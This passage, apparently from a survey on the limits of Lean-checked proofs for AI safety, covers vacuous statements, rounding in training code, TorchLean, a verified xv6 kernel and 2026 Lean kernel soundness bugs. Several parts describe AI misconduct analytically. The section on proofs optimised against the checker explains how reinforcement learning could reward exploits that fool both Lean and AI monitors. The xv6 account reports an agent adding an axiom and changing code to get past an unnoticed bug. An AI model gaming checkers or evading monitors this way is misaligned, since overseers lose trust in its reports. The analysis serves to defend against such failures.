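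Other contradictions are much harder to spot. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes a Lean theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics. The theorem assumes a list of all the zeros in one quarter of the complex plane, in order of increasing real part, whereas the source orders them by absolute value. No list ordered by real part can exist. Zeros far along the source's list lie close to the real axis, and a mirror symmetry turns each of them into another zero with a tiny real part, so whichever zero came first, another would have a smaller real part. The proof compiled, and every language model asked to judge the translation accepted it.

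Automated provers can exploit such errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. One theorem concerned an infinite word that repeats with smallest period N. Its Lean version assumed that no number below N is a period, but did not exclude 0, which is a period of every word. A model derived a contradiction from this hypothesis and used it to prove the theorem. The proof was valid for the statement as written, so the kernel correctly accepted it. The statement has since been fixed.

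### Bounds that hold only locally

The nightly argument can fail if the curvature bound holds in only part of the ball. Suppose the curvature is −1 within 0.3 of θ₀ and −3 further out. With λ = 2, η = 0.1 and a gradient of 0.5 at θ₀, the parameter of a one-parameter model can pass a distance of 0.3 from θ₀ at the ninth step. The penalty is too weak beyond that distance, so the steps get longer, and the parameter passes a distance of 0.5 at the sixteenth step and keeps moving away.

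Replying that the parameters stay within 0.3 because the step contracts there would be circular. The proof has to produce a radius no larger than the one in which its bounds hold. If the gradient at θ₀ were at most 0.25, the radius would be 0.25 and the argument would work. *Implicit Regularization of the Deep Inverse Prior Trained with Inertia* (2025) avoids this circularity by showing that training stays within a radius R′ and using its local bound, which holds within R, only under the explicit condition that R′ is less than R. *SGD* (2019) warns of circular proofs in the literature, which show that the parameters converge to a bounded region by using an assumption that already requires them to stay in one.

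### "For each" and "for all at once"

The safety argument needs a single G that bounds the gradient at θ₀ on every night. The weaker statement, that for each night there is some G, is true of any data because every gradient has finite length. If the gradient has length t/10 on night t, each night has its own bound, but by night 100 the gradient's length and the radius are both 10. In Lean, the two statements differ only in the order of "there exists G" and "for all t". The regression theorem whose constants could depend on the dataset had the same fault as the weaker statement.

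Careful projects make this mistake too. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, report a case that Scharf noticed in Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of equal spheres. The formalized theorem bounds a packing's density within a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c could depend on the packing. The intended theorem has one c for all packings. In both versions, the bound approaches π/√18 for each packing as r grows, but only the intended version gives a single r large enough to bring the bound within a chosen distance of π/√18 for every packing.

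A statement can also be false because it claims that a single constant works in every case when none does. Mei and Douglas found such a statement in a set of graduate-level problems. For the function eᶻ, it implies that some C satisfies |z| ≤ C|z|² for every z in the unit disc. For each nonzero z, C must be at least 1/|z|, which grows without limit as z approaches zero. Because the Lean version faithfully translated the false claim, comparing the two could not reveal the error, but a numerical check did.

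### Constants that make a bound useless

If the penalty is only slightly stronger than the negative curvature, say μ = 0.001, the nightly theorem still holds, but the radius is 500 and the bound on how far the scores can move is 50. Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, the company learns nothing from this bound.

A provable K for a deep network tends to be large because the layers' constants multiply. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) bounds the error that compression causes in a transformer by multiplying each layer's error by the constants of all later layers. With 32 layers and constants of 2, the bound multiplies an error in the first layer by 2³¹, or about two billion. With constants of 1.1, the factor is only about 19, so the bound's usefulness depends on the constants, which someone has to measure or prove. The Lean file covers two layers, and the paper leaves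 the extension to more layers as a standard induction outside Lean.

### The hard part as a hypothesis

The following theorem has an impressive name and a short proof by induction:

```lean
theorem retraining_safe {Θ : Type} (Safe : Θ → Prop)
    (step : Θ → Θ) (θ₀ : Θ) (h₀ : Safe θ₀)
    (hstep : ∀ θ, Safe θ → Safe (step θ)) :
    ∀ k : ℕ, Safe (step^[k] θ₀)
```

In words, if the first model is safe and each training step keeps a safe model safe (`hstep`), then every later model is safe. The theorem is not vacuous, since a step that changes nothing satisfies `hstep`, but proving `hstep` for real training is the whole safety problem.

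In a long development this is harder to see, because the assumption may be inside a definition with a harmless name. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), on a result in quantum complexity theory, describes an audit procedure for finding such assumptions. The procedure searches the source for words such as "Bridge", "Package" and "Assumptions", and classes a theorem as unfaithful if it has extra hypotheses, changed quantifiers or a "packaged conclusion".

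Definitions can cause the same problem without any hypothesis. *SpecGuard* (2026) concerns Lean proofs that a coding task's tests conflict with its description. A manual audit of 60 of these proofs found one in which the definitions alone implied that the test fails. The conflict was real, but the proof would have worked whatever the test checked.

A proof can legitimately assume a hard result if the reader can see the assumption. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) states results missing from the library as explicit, named hypotheses. It also records the origin of conditions that the source text leaves out, and separately labels those that exist only because of the Lean encoding. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, automates part of this record-keeping. It reports which hypotheses a proof uses, and lists an outside result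 as a condition only if one of those hypotheses refers to it.

### Witnesses against vacuity

A witness is an example that satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses at once, which proves that they don't contradict each other. One witness for the nightly argument is the loss −½θ² − ½θ with λ = 2, η = 0.1 and the score 0.58 − 0.1θ. The parameter approaches 0.5 and the score approaches 0.53, so the example also proves that neither bound can be tightened.

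A constant loss would also be a witness, but a poor one, because the model's parameters never change and so the example doesn't show whether the hypotheses permit any learning. Even a good witness shows only that the hypotheses can all be true at once. The company still has to show that they are true of its own model.

Witnesses can be hard to build. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a geometry proof formalised in Lean and identifies vacuity as the most important failure that successful compilation can't rule out. Wolf spaces are known examples that could show the proof's geometric definitions are not empty, but nobody has constructed them in Lean. The proof also relied on results from the literature, any of which might have been formalised as a false statement. The project reduced that risk by proving such results in Lean one at a time.

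Mei and Douglas use an easier test that needs no example. They replace the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless proposition and see whether the old proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the hypotheses are probably contradictory. They found the problem with the Fresnel theorem this way. Their vacuity checks flagged 12 of 617 statements from research-level Lean projects, and experts confirmed four of the 12 as defective. The test can miss a contradiction that the proof doesn't use. It would probably not flag Zhang and Shum's version of Zoutendijk's theorem, because the proof follows the textbook argument even though nothing satisfies the theorem's hypotheses in one dimension.

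Contradictions between specifications can also be proved. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software, accepts a formal proof that several specifications can each be implemented on their own, but that no implementation satisfies them all.

### A published case: the coding agent's scaffold

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) base an argument about AI safety on theorems checked in Lean. The argument concerns a coding agent that repeatedly revises its own work. The model's weights (its trained parameters) stay frozen, but the agent can rewrite its scaffold (the tools, tests and prompts around the model). The researchers ask whether frozen weights are good evidence that the agent will run out of room to improve.

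Suppose each draft has a quality between 0 and 1, and round t raises the expected quality by at least gₜ. Adding up the rounds gives a cancelling sum like the one for gradient descent, so the gains total at most 1 minus the starting quality. An agent that starts at 0.4 can gain 0.1 in at most six rounds. The paper's criterion has two parts:

- If quality can never exceed a fixed ceiling B, the gains have a finite sum and must shrink towards zero.
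- If every round gains at least some fixed c > 0, expected quality eventually passes every bound, so there is no fixed ceiling.

As printed, the second part uses the same setting as the first theorem, where quality is at most 1. No agent can gain c forever on that scale, so this part is vacuous. However, the proof never uses the upper limit, and without it there is a simple example, a quality that rises by c every round. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the result depends on the bounded scale. A score such as the share of tests passed has to level off at 1 even if the agent is learning to solve ever harder problems.

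#### M1 and M2

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make two assumptions to apply the criterion to frozen weights W. M1 is that rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of changes the agent can reach while W stays the same. M2 is that W sets a ceiling V*(W) on the quality of anything the agent can reach, whatever scaffold the model builds. They conclude that the agent levels off at or below V*(W), and that only a change to the weights or architecture can raise this ceiling. But the agent's progress may be uneven because of M1, so auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model.

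The Lean theorem behind this conclusion is the first part of the criterion with B = V*(W). It limits the total gains. The paper's proof of the last step, that quality settles at some value, is only in prose. The theorem does not use M1, so the Lean check adds no support for the recommendation to audit the scaffold, which depends on M1. M2 is automatically true on a scale that ends at 1, because 1 can serve as the ceiling. It is informative about a particular model only if that model's ceiling is lower, and the paper states that nobody has measured either assumption.

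#### The conjecture that Lean refuted

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also consider an orchestrator, a program that runs several workers with different scaffolds and keeps the best answer. They had conjectured that an orchestrator could have a higher ceiling than its best worker, but they credit Lean with exposing a counterexample. In it, two workers can each reach only one answer, and their answers are different but equally good, so choosing between them gains nothing. The corrected theorem is that the orchestrator's ceiling always equals the best worker's.

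The corrected theorem is easy to over-read because a worker's ceiling is the quality it can reach on its best task, not the number of tasks it can solve. If one worker solves only task A and another solves only task B, both workers and the orchestrator have a ceiling of 1, but the orchestrator solves both tasks. According to the paper, the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt keeps growing with more attempts, though someone or something then has to recognise the right answer.

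#### Witnesses and limits

Several of the other theorems come with Lean-checked witnesses. One concerns a fixed pool of workers whose answers a program combines by weighted vote. It assumes that no weighted vote of the pool has an error rate below ε₀, and that every worker the program consults beats chance by γ on tasks reweighted towards earlier failures. Both assumptions can hold for at most ln(1/ε₀)/(2γ²) rounds, or 115 rounds if ε₀ and γ are both 0.1. The witness shows that they can hold together before they conflict. A different bound in the paper grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and the paper calls it close to vacuous after many of them.

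Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues state that Lean verified the algebra but not M1, M2 or the assumption that each round improves the draft. They describe the formalisation as a safeguard against invented derivations, since an AI system helped draft the paper. One theorem, on performance on new tasks, assumes a bound published in 1998, so the paper's index lists the theorem separately.

The paper's experiments test the assumptions only indirectly. On 55 real software issues, the average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for the stronger of two models. Tasks already solved count as zero gain, which would lower the average even without a ceiling. In 401 development sessions with AI, the amount of changed code also fell from commit to commit, but 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools had the same pattern. The paper specifies, but does not run, a direct test of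 M1 that would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and count how many tasks the agent can solve at each stage.

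## How far is the checked mathematics from the code that trains and runs a model?

The descent lemma and the contraction theorem are about real numbers, exact gradients and a single update rule. A training run uses numbers with only a few significant digits, gradients that a library computes automatically, and programs that run on many graphics processors (GPUs) at once. Rounding alone can cancel a decrease that the lemma guarantees. Researchers have verified several links between the mathematics and the running code, but a large gap remains in verifying the GPU programs that do most of the arithmetic.

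### A step that rounding cancels

Bfloat16 is a 16-bit number format that developers often use to train large models. It keeps eight significant binary digits, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. Just below 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 1/256 apart, so the largest bfloat16 number below 1 is 0.99609375.

For the loss f(θ) = ½θ² at θ = 1, the gradient and the smoothness constant L are both 1. A gradient step with learning rate η = 0.001 therefore reduces the weight to 0.999 in exact arithmetic, and the descent lemma guarantees that the loss falls by at least 0.0009995. But bfloat16 can't represent 0.999. The nearest values it can represent are 0.99609375 and 1.0, and 1.0 is closer, so the computer stores 1.0 and the loss stays at 0.5. Every later step repeats the same calculation, so after a thousand steps the weight is still 1.0, whereas in exact arithmetic it would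 be about 0.37.

The lemma is still true, but the computer did not perform the update that it describes. A version of the lemma that allows for errors covers this case. Suppose the actual step is −ηg for some vector g, and write e for the error g − ∇f(θ). If η is at most 1/L, the general inequality for f(y) gives

f(θ − ηg) ≤ f(θ) − (η/2)‖∇f(θ)‖² + (η/2)‖e‖².

The loss is still guaranteed to fall if the error is shorter than the gradient. In the example the stored weight did not move, so g is 0, the error is as long as the gradient, and the guaranteed decrease is zero. The earlier bound on accumulated errors, ε/(1 − q), does not help either. With ε = 0.001 and q = 0.999, it guarantees only that the weight is within 1 of the minimum, which was already true at the start.

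Developers usually avoid the problem by keeping a second copy of every weight in a 32-bit format, whose numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. Each step updates the 32-bit copy, where small updates can add up, and then rounds it to bfloat16 for the next gradient computation. In the example, the 32-bit copy is 0.999 after the first step, and the bfloat16 copy stays at 1.0. After the second step, the 32-bit copy is 0.998, which is closer to 0.99609375 than to 1.0, so the bfloat16 copy becomes 0.99609375. The second copy takes four more bytes per weight, or 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

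The code still differs from the mathematics in one way. It evaluates the gradient at the rounded weights but applies it to the 32-bit weights. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a weight by at most about 0.4%, so by L-smoothness it changes the gradient by at most 0.004L‖θ‖. If the loss is sharply curved or the gradient is small, this bound can exceed the length of the gradient, and the inequality then no longer guarantees a decrease in the loss.

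### Equal formulas, different results

Two formulas that are equal for real numbers can give different results on a computer. Softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. For the scores 100 and 0, e¹⁰⁰ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, but the largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The computer records infinity, divides infinity by infinity and gets "not a number". Subtracting the largest score from every score first doesn't change the exact probabilities, and the computer then correctly gets almost exactly 1 and 0. Both programs compute the same function over the real numbers, so a proof about real numbers can't show that one of them fails.

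The order of additions can also change the result. In bfloat16, subtracting 0.001 from 1.0 twice leaves 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first and subtracting their sum gives 0.99609375. GPUs add up thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on timing, so two runs of the same code on the same data may give slightly different gradients. Training on many machines adds another sum, since the machines have to combine their gradients. A theorem about such a run has to hold for every order that could occur.

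### Verified gradients

Libraries such as PyTorch compute gradients by automatic differentiation. They record the simple operations that make up the loss as a graph, then work backwards through it with the chain rule. For the earlier loss ½(ab − 1)² with a = 2 and b = 3, the forward pass computes u = ab = 6, v = u − 1 = 5 and a loss of 12.5. The backward pass computes a derivative of 5 with respect to both v and u, then 5b = 15 with respect to a and 5a = 10 with respect to b.

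If several later operations use the same value, the library has to add up their contributions to the derivative. For a × a, each use of a contributes a, which gives 2a. A program that kept only one contribution would return half the correct derivative. Training with this bug might still lower the loss, so a developer could easily miss it.

Selsam, Liang and Dill gave an early answer in 2017 with Certigrad, a system built in Lean for training models that make random choices during computation. They proved that the gradients it samples are correct on average, as the noisy descent inequality assumes. They also used it to train a small generative model, which performed comparably to the same model in TensorFlow, a standard library. The proof was about real numbers, but the training run used floating-point numbers.

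George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, present a much broader Lean framework. Users write a network in a style close to PyTorch's, and TorchLean can run it, differentiate it and check bounds on its outputs. Suppose a graph G computes the function F. TorchLean's theorem on gradients is that

backprop(G, x, s) = (DF(x))ᵀ s,

where DF(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives and s gives a weight to each output. A loss has a single output, so s is 1 and the right-hand side is the ordinary gradient. The theorem has three main hypotheses:

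- The graph is finite and has no loops, and every operation receives inputs of the right shape.
- All numbers are real numbers.
- The derivative rule for each operation in the graph is correct.

The last hypothesis would hide most of the work if nobody proved it, but George and colleagues prove it for many operations.

| Part of a model | Status of the derivative rule |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, convolution, softmax, layer normalisation, attention without a mask | Proved for all inputs |
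| ReLU, logarithm, square root, maximum | Proved away from problem points, such as an input of exactly 0 to ReLU |
| Complete GPT-style models, decoder blocks with a causal mask, pooling, GPU programs | Not covered |

A causal mask stops a language model from using later words when it predicts the next one. The theorem therefore covers many of the model's components but not yet the whole model.

The proof uses an intermediate result that, according to the paper, holds for any number type with the right operations, including floating-point numbers. As printed, that claim is too broad. For the simple function wx, the result requires (w × a) × b to equal a × (w × b). In 32-bit arithmetic with w = a = 10³⁰ and b = 10⁻³⁰, the left side is infinite and the right side is about 10³⁰. The final theorem is unaffected because it covers only real numbers, but a claim about floating-point gradients needs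 a separate error bound.

### Number formats

TorchLean has two formal descriptions of 32-bit arithmetic. One computes each exact result and then rounds it, which is convenient for proofs about accumulated error. The other reproduces the result bit by bit, including infinities and "not a number", and can run inside Lean. George and colleagues prove that the two agree for basic arithmetic and square roots, as long as every result stays finite.

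They do not prove that any actual processor matches the bit-level description. A theorem about a deployed system has to assume this, and the paper names the hypothesis `RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec`. It can be false for ordinary reasons. Some compiler settings replace very small numbers with zero, and others merge a multiplication and an addition so that the processor rounds once instead of twice. The main standard for floating-point arithmetic, IEEE 754, also leaves functions such as eˣ largely to software libraries, whose results can differ in the last digits.

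A developer could avoid the hypothesis by running everything in the bit-level model, but that would be far too slow for training. In one experiment on a small neural controller, a search step took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in the bit-level model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

### Exported model files

Many verification tools can't read a PyTorch program directly, so developers first convert the model to an exchange format such as ONNX. Some converters record the operations that the model performs on one sample input. If the model treats long inputs differently and the sample was short, the converted file leaves out the code for long inputs. A tool may then prove something about the file that is false of the original program.

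Models written in TorchLean need no such conversion, but the framework still has to translate the program into a graph. George and colleagues prove that this translation preserves the results of a restricted class of programs, and they leave arbitrary programs to future work.

Models from elsewhere still need a converter. One test used 30 cases from a standard verification benchmark of networks that read handwritten digits, and a Python script converted the ONNX files for Lean. TorchLean's best methods established the required property in 6 cases. An external solver reported success in 13, but its bounds count as verified only after Lean has checked them. Even the 6 successes depend on the Python script and on the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which the Lean program used to run the checks and which Lean's kernel cannot reason about.

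### GPU programs

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. A fused kernel combines several operations to save time moving data in and out of memory. FlashAttention, a well-known example, computes attention block by block and never stores the full table of scores.

TorchLean contains a theorem that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention. The paper's simplified listing defines FlashAttention as ordinary attention and ignores the block sizes, so the proof is the single word `rfl`, meaning that the two sides are equal by definition. The theorem specifies what a fused program should compute, but as George and colleagues point out, it does not verify any particular GPU program.

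TorchLean treats each GPU program as an external function attached to a formally specified operation, and assumes that the program's result is close enough to the specified one. This assumption has conditions on the arrays' shapes and number format, their layout in memory and the order of additions. Where nobody has proved that the results agree, TorchLean relies on tests and records the agreement as an assumption. Some of the programs call cuBLAS, a matrix library from the GPU manufacturer Nvidia, whose behaviour Lean doesn't check either.

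### Certificates that failed

A robustness certificate is a proof that small changes to an input can't change a classifier's answer. TorchLean's example is a linear classifier for 8-by-8-pixel images of digits. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker certified 318 of the 360 against any change of up to 0.02 in each input value. The checker certifies an image only if the lower bound on the predicted digit's score is above the upper bound on every other digit's score.

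Suppose the predicted digit leads by 0.0001 in exact arithmetic, but rounding can move each score by 0.001. The certificate is valid for the mathematical network, yet the running network may give a different answer. According to George and colleagues, Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that numerical error can refute robustness claims about verified networks. George and colleagues also cite Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, who argued in 2025 that a method can be sound for a network over the real numbers but unsound for the deployed floating-point network.

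These findings show that certificates can fail in this way, but not how often ordinary rounding makes them fail. A verifier can prevent these failures by including rounding in its bounds and requiring a lead larger than the possible error. The bounds must cover the number format and every order of additions that the deployed system might use.

### A closed proof for ordinary software

Proofs about ordinary software have come much closer to the hardware. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a Rocq proof about xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system. The proof covers the bytes of the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. It uses a detailed model of a RISC-V computer that includes interrupts, power failures and memory shared between processor cores.

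One result is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world`, apart from a specified set of errors. The result covers the operating system and the programs involved in the command, however the work is divided among eight processor cores.

| Measure | xv6 verification |
|---|---|
| Code in the operating system's core | 6,657 lines, compiled to 8,725 processor instructions |
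| Proof | About 1.6 million lines, or some 240 per line of code |
| Time | 102 days, including building the framework |
| Bugs in xv6 | 11, of which 10 were in the core and one in the search program `grep` |
| Bugs elsewhere | One in the processor model and one in the tool that translates the model into Lean |

AI agents, mainly Claude Code, wrote most of the proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach, and their prompts were about three times as long as the paper. The agents were good at detailed proofs but poor at choosing abstractions and reasoning about concurrency. One agent changed the xv6 code and added an axiom, which got it past a bug it had not noticed.

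Late in the project, the researchers discovered that their crash-recovery theorem assumed a fresh copy of the original disk after every reboot, so it did not cover files that a user had changed before the crash. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

The bug in the processor model was also serious, because one core could delete an entry from the table that controls memory access and another core could accidentally restore it. The researchers found this when they could not complete a proof. They also tested their model by running short programs on an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor, then proving that the model allows the results they observed. These tests increase confidence in the model, but they can't establish that it matches every RISC-V computer.

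The theorem specifies which outputs are allowed but does not guarantee any output, so a system that printed nothing would satisfy it. It also does not rule out one process leaking data to another.

### Why training code is harder

The first difficulty is writing the specification. A correct training step can produce slightly different numbers depending on the order of additions, whereas `echo hello world` has a single correct output. The specification has to define how much variation is acceptable, and a proof has to track that variation through every later step. An error that is harmless in one step may grow over a million steps if the update is not a contraction.

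The hardware is also harder to model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started from an existing formal model of the RISC-V processor, published by the organisation that maintains the design, and added the shared memory and devices themselves. Verifying a training run would require comparable models of the GPUs and the network that connects them, and a way to verify or replace the manufacturer's libraries. A large run also involves far more parallel work than eight processor cores handle, and it has to keep running when individual machines fail.

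The code also keeps changing, and a proof about one version may not apply to the next. Each time the researchers changed and recompiled xv6, an agent needed several hours to repair the proofs. The code for a large training run is much bigger, and developers revise it often to support new hardware and make it faster.

Verifying the finished model would avoid the need for a proof about the training code, but current methods do not scale to large language models. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that networks in the main verification competition have between a few hundred and a few million parameters, whereas large language models can have hundreds of billions. Few methods cover the whole machine-learning pipeline, and data processing gets little attention. A certificate for one set of weights does not carry over to the next, so a company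 that retrained its model every night would have to verify it again every night.

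## Can the checker and the formal statement be trusted?

In the summer of 2026, Lean's kernel turned out to have several faults that let it accept invalid proofs. Lean's developers have fixed the known ones, and running several independent checkers makes it much harder for an invalid proof to pass. But no checker can verify that a theorem's formal statement matches its description in prose. For a short result like the descent lemma, which readers can also check on paper, a misleading statement is a more serious risk than an invalid proof.

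### The kernel faults of 2026

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept an invalid proof. The worst allow a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true, from which every other statement follows. Lean has had such bugs, and Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that people have also found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

On 22 July, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes (2026), exploiting the bug required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

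Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file contained no "sorry" and the kernel accepted it, but the proof was invalid.

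Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, later published a postmortem, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day.

Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two above, and for one further possible bug. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more routes to a proof of `False`, which he had found using the company's internal models. Version 4.33.1 closed all three on 21 August. According to Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.34.0, these routes work only on deliberately constructed input. They matter to someone checking a proof from an untrusted source, but not to a mathematician checking ordinary work.

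### What a second checker catches

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking an untrusted proof against a trusted statement. It builds the proof inside a sandbox that limits what the proof's code can do. It then exports the result as plain data, compares the exported theorem with the trusted statement, and passes the proof to the kernel. The export contains no code to run, so a malicious program in the original files cannot interfere with the check. This protected comparator users from the bug that Hulin found.

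Comparator can't help if the kernel wrongly accepts the exported proof, as it did with the Collatz "disproof". Replay tools have the same limitation because they send every compiled definition and theorem through the same kernel again. They catch a theorem that some program inserted without a check, but catching the kernel's own faults requires a different kernel.

The main alternative checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Comparator can run nanoda alongside Lean's official kernel, but the user has to switch this on, according to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Another checker, lean4lean, is written in Lean. Its paper, *Lean4Lean* (2026), reports that it can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. But its code derives from that kernel, so Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some of the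 same bugs.

The table covers the Collatz fault and the three that Selsam reported. The results for Selsam's three come from Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.33.1.

| Fault | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| A missing check on certain data types (the Collatz "disproof") | Did not have this fault, but a week-old version accepted the proof because of an unrelated bug | Had the same fault |
| The kernel's record of earlier comparisons | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
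| The test for whether something is a proposition | Accepted the invalid proof | Probably unaffected |
| A memory fault in the software that runs Lean programs | Unaffected | Not reported |

No checker in the table is known to have caught everything. If two checkers each independently missed one error in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million. That calculation applies to accidental errors, but an attacker can look for a fault in each checker and build one proof that exploits both faults, as the Collatz file did. Kumar believes the file's match with the old nanoda bug was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

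De Moura concludes that independent kernels still work, because the file needed two distinct bugs in two implementations. This is a good reason to add more kernels, provided users keep them up to date and their authors don't copy one another's code. Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 promise investment in more testing and more independent checkers.

The Lean Kernel Arena publicly tests each checker on invalid proofs that it should reject and valid ones that it should accept. It ranks the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. A new exploit can become a permanent test for every checker, but the tests can't cover a fault that nobody has thought of.

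### Proofs optimised against the checker

Lean is attractive for training language models because it can score every attempted proof automatically. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more common, and an invalid proof that passes the checker gets the same reward as a valid one. An exploit that proves `False` would work on every problem, so it would get more reward than any method of writing valid proofs.

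We can estimate the strength of this incentive with the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, an exploit always succeeds, and the reference model tries the exploit once in 10,000 attempts. With a penalty strength of τ = 0.05, the best policy multiplies the odds of using the exploit by exp(0.7/0.05), or about 1.2 million, and so uses it in about 99% of attempts. A model that never tries the exploit can't learn it this way, but a large training run gives it many chances to do so.

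The damage might extend beyond Lean. If developers also use AI monitors to catch cheating, training favours exploits that the monitors miss. A model that has learned to get past both Lean and the monitors might also be good at misleading people. This is still a prediction. Lean's notes attribute the three faults Selsam reported to adversarial testing, so those faults are evidence that models can find such faults, but not that training taught a model to cheat.

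There are reasons to expect people to catch such cheating. The Collatz exploit worked only by sending a malformed definition directly to the kernel. Writing the same definition as ordinary Lean code produces an error, which would have warned anyone who tried it. An exported proof is also a fixed file that experts can examine with any tools for as long as they like.

But someone has to be suspicious enough to look. Experts immediately examine a supposed disproof of a famous conjecture, but an invalid proof of a plausible lemma about training might go unnoticed in a large AI-written library. Developers can mix statements known to be false into the training problems, since any accepted proof of one reveals an exploit. A model that can recognise implausible statements might still learn to cheat only on plausible ones.

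### Checking 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Reading them at one line per second without a break would take a person 197 days.

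Sutherland (2026) reported the first results the same day in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files compiled without errors in Lean 4.33.1, which includes the fixes described above, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The full proof also passed nanoda in about 28 minutes. Sutherland ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, an AI system from the same company, but the verdicts came from ordinary programs that anyone could run.

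A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) stated that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and that several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Such a guarantee still depends on a correct formal description of Lean's rules and on the computer that runs the checker. Even so, an invalid proof is very unlikely to have passed all these checkers.

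The communities' first criterion, however, was that the statement be correct. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann Hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. The short definition requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the point 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to give it one.

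### When undefined means zero

In Lean, a function must return a value for every input of the right type. Mathlib therefore assigns a value, usually 0, where ordinary mathematics has none. This doesn't make the system inconsistent. For example, Mathlib sets x/0 to 0, but its theorem that (x/y) × y = x requires y to be non-zero. The convention lets users write an expression without first proving that it is defined, but it can also make a true theorem misleading.

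| Expression | Value in Mathlib | Claim that can then be true but misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The integral of a function that has no finite integral | 0 | "The expected loss is at most ε", when the average loss is infinite |
| The derivative at a point where there is none | 0 | "Training stopped where the loss is flat", when it stopped at a corner |
| log 0 | 0 | "The loss is 0", when the model gave the correct word probability 0 |
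| 0/0 | 0 | "The error rate is 0", when nobody ran any tests |
| The least upper bound of an unbounded set of real numbers | 0 | "The worst possible harm is 0", when there is no limit to the harm |

Take the expected loss. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 on half of all questions, 4 on a quarter, 8 on an eighth and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. Mathlib's standard integral is 0 here, so the following inequality holds for every ε of at least 0:

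```lean
∫ q, loss q ∂P ≤ ε
```

Here P is the distribution of questions. The kernel correctly accepts a proof of this inequality, but a reader who concludes that the loss is usually small would be badly wrong. Adding the hypothesis `Integrable loss P` rules out this example. For non-negative losses, Mathlib also has a second integral that can be infinite. If the loss is measurable and always lies between 0 and 1, as many generalisation bounds assume, it has an expectation and the problem doesn't arise.

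The derivative convention matters for networks that use ReLU. The loss f(θ) = θ + max(0, θ) has slope 1 to the left of zero and slope 2 to the right, so moving left always lowers it. It has no derivative at zero, so Mathlib defines `deriv f 0` as 0. A theorem that training reaches a point where `deriv` is zero could therefore describe a point where the loss can still fall. The Lean version of the descent lemma avoids this problem because its hypothesis `HasFDerivAt` requires the derivative to exist.

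### A correct theorem about utility

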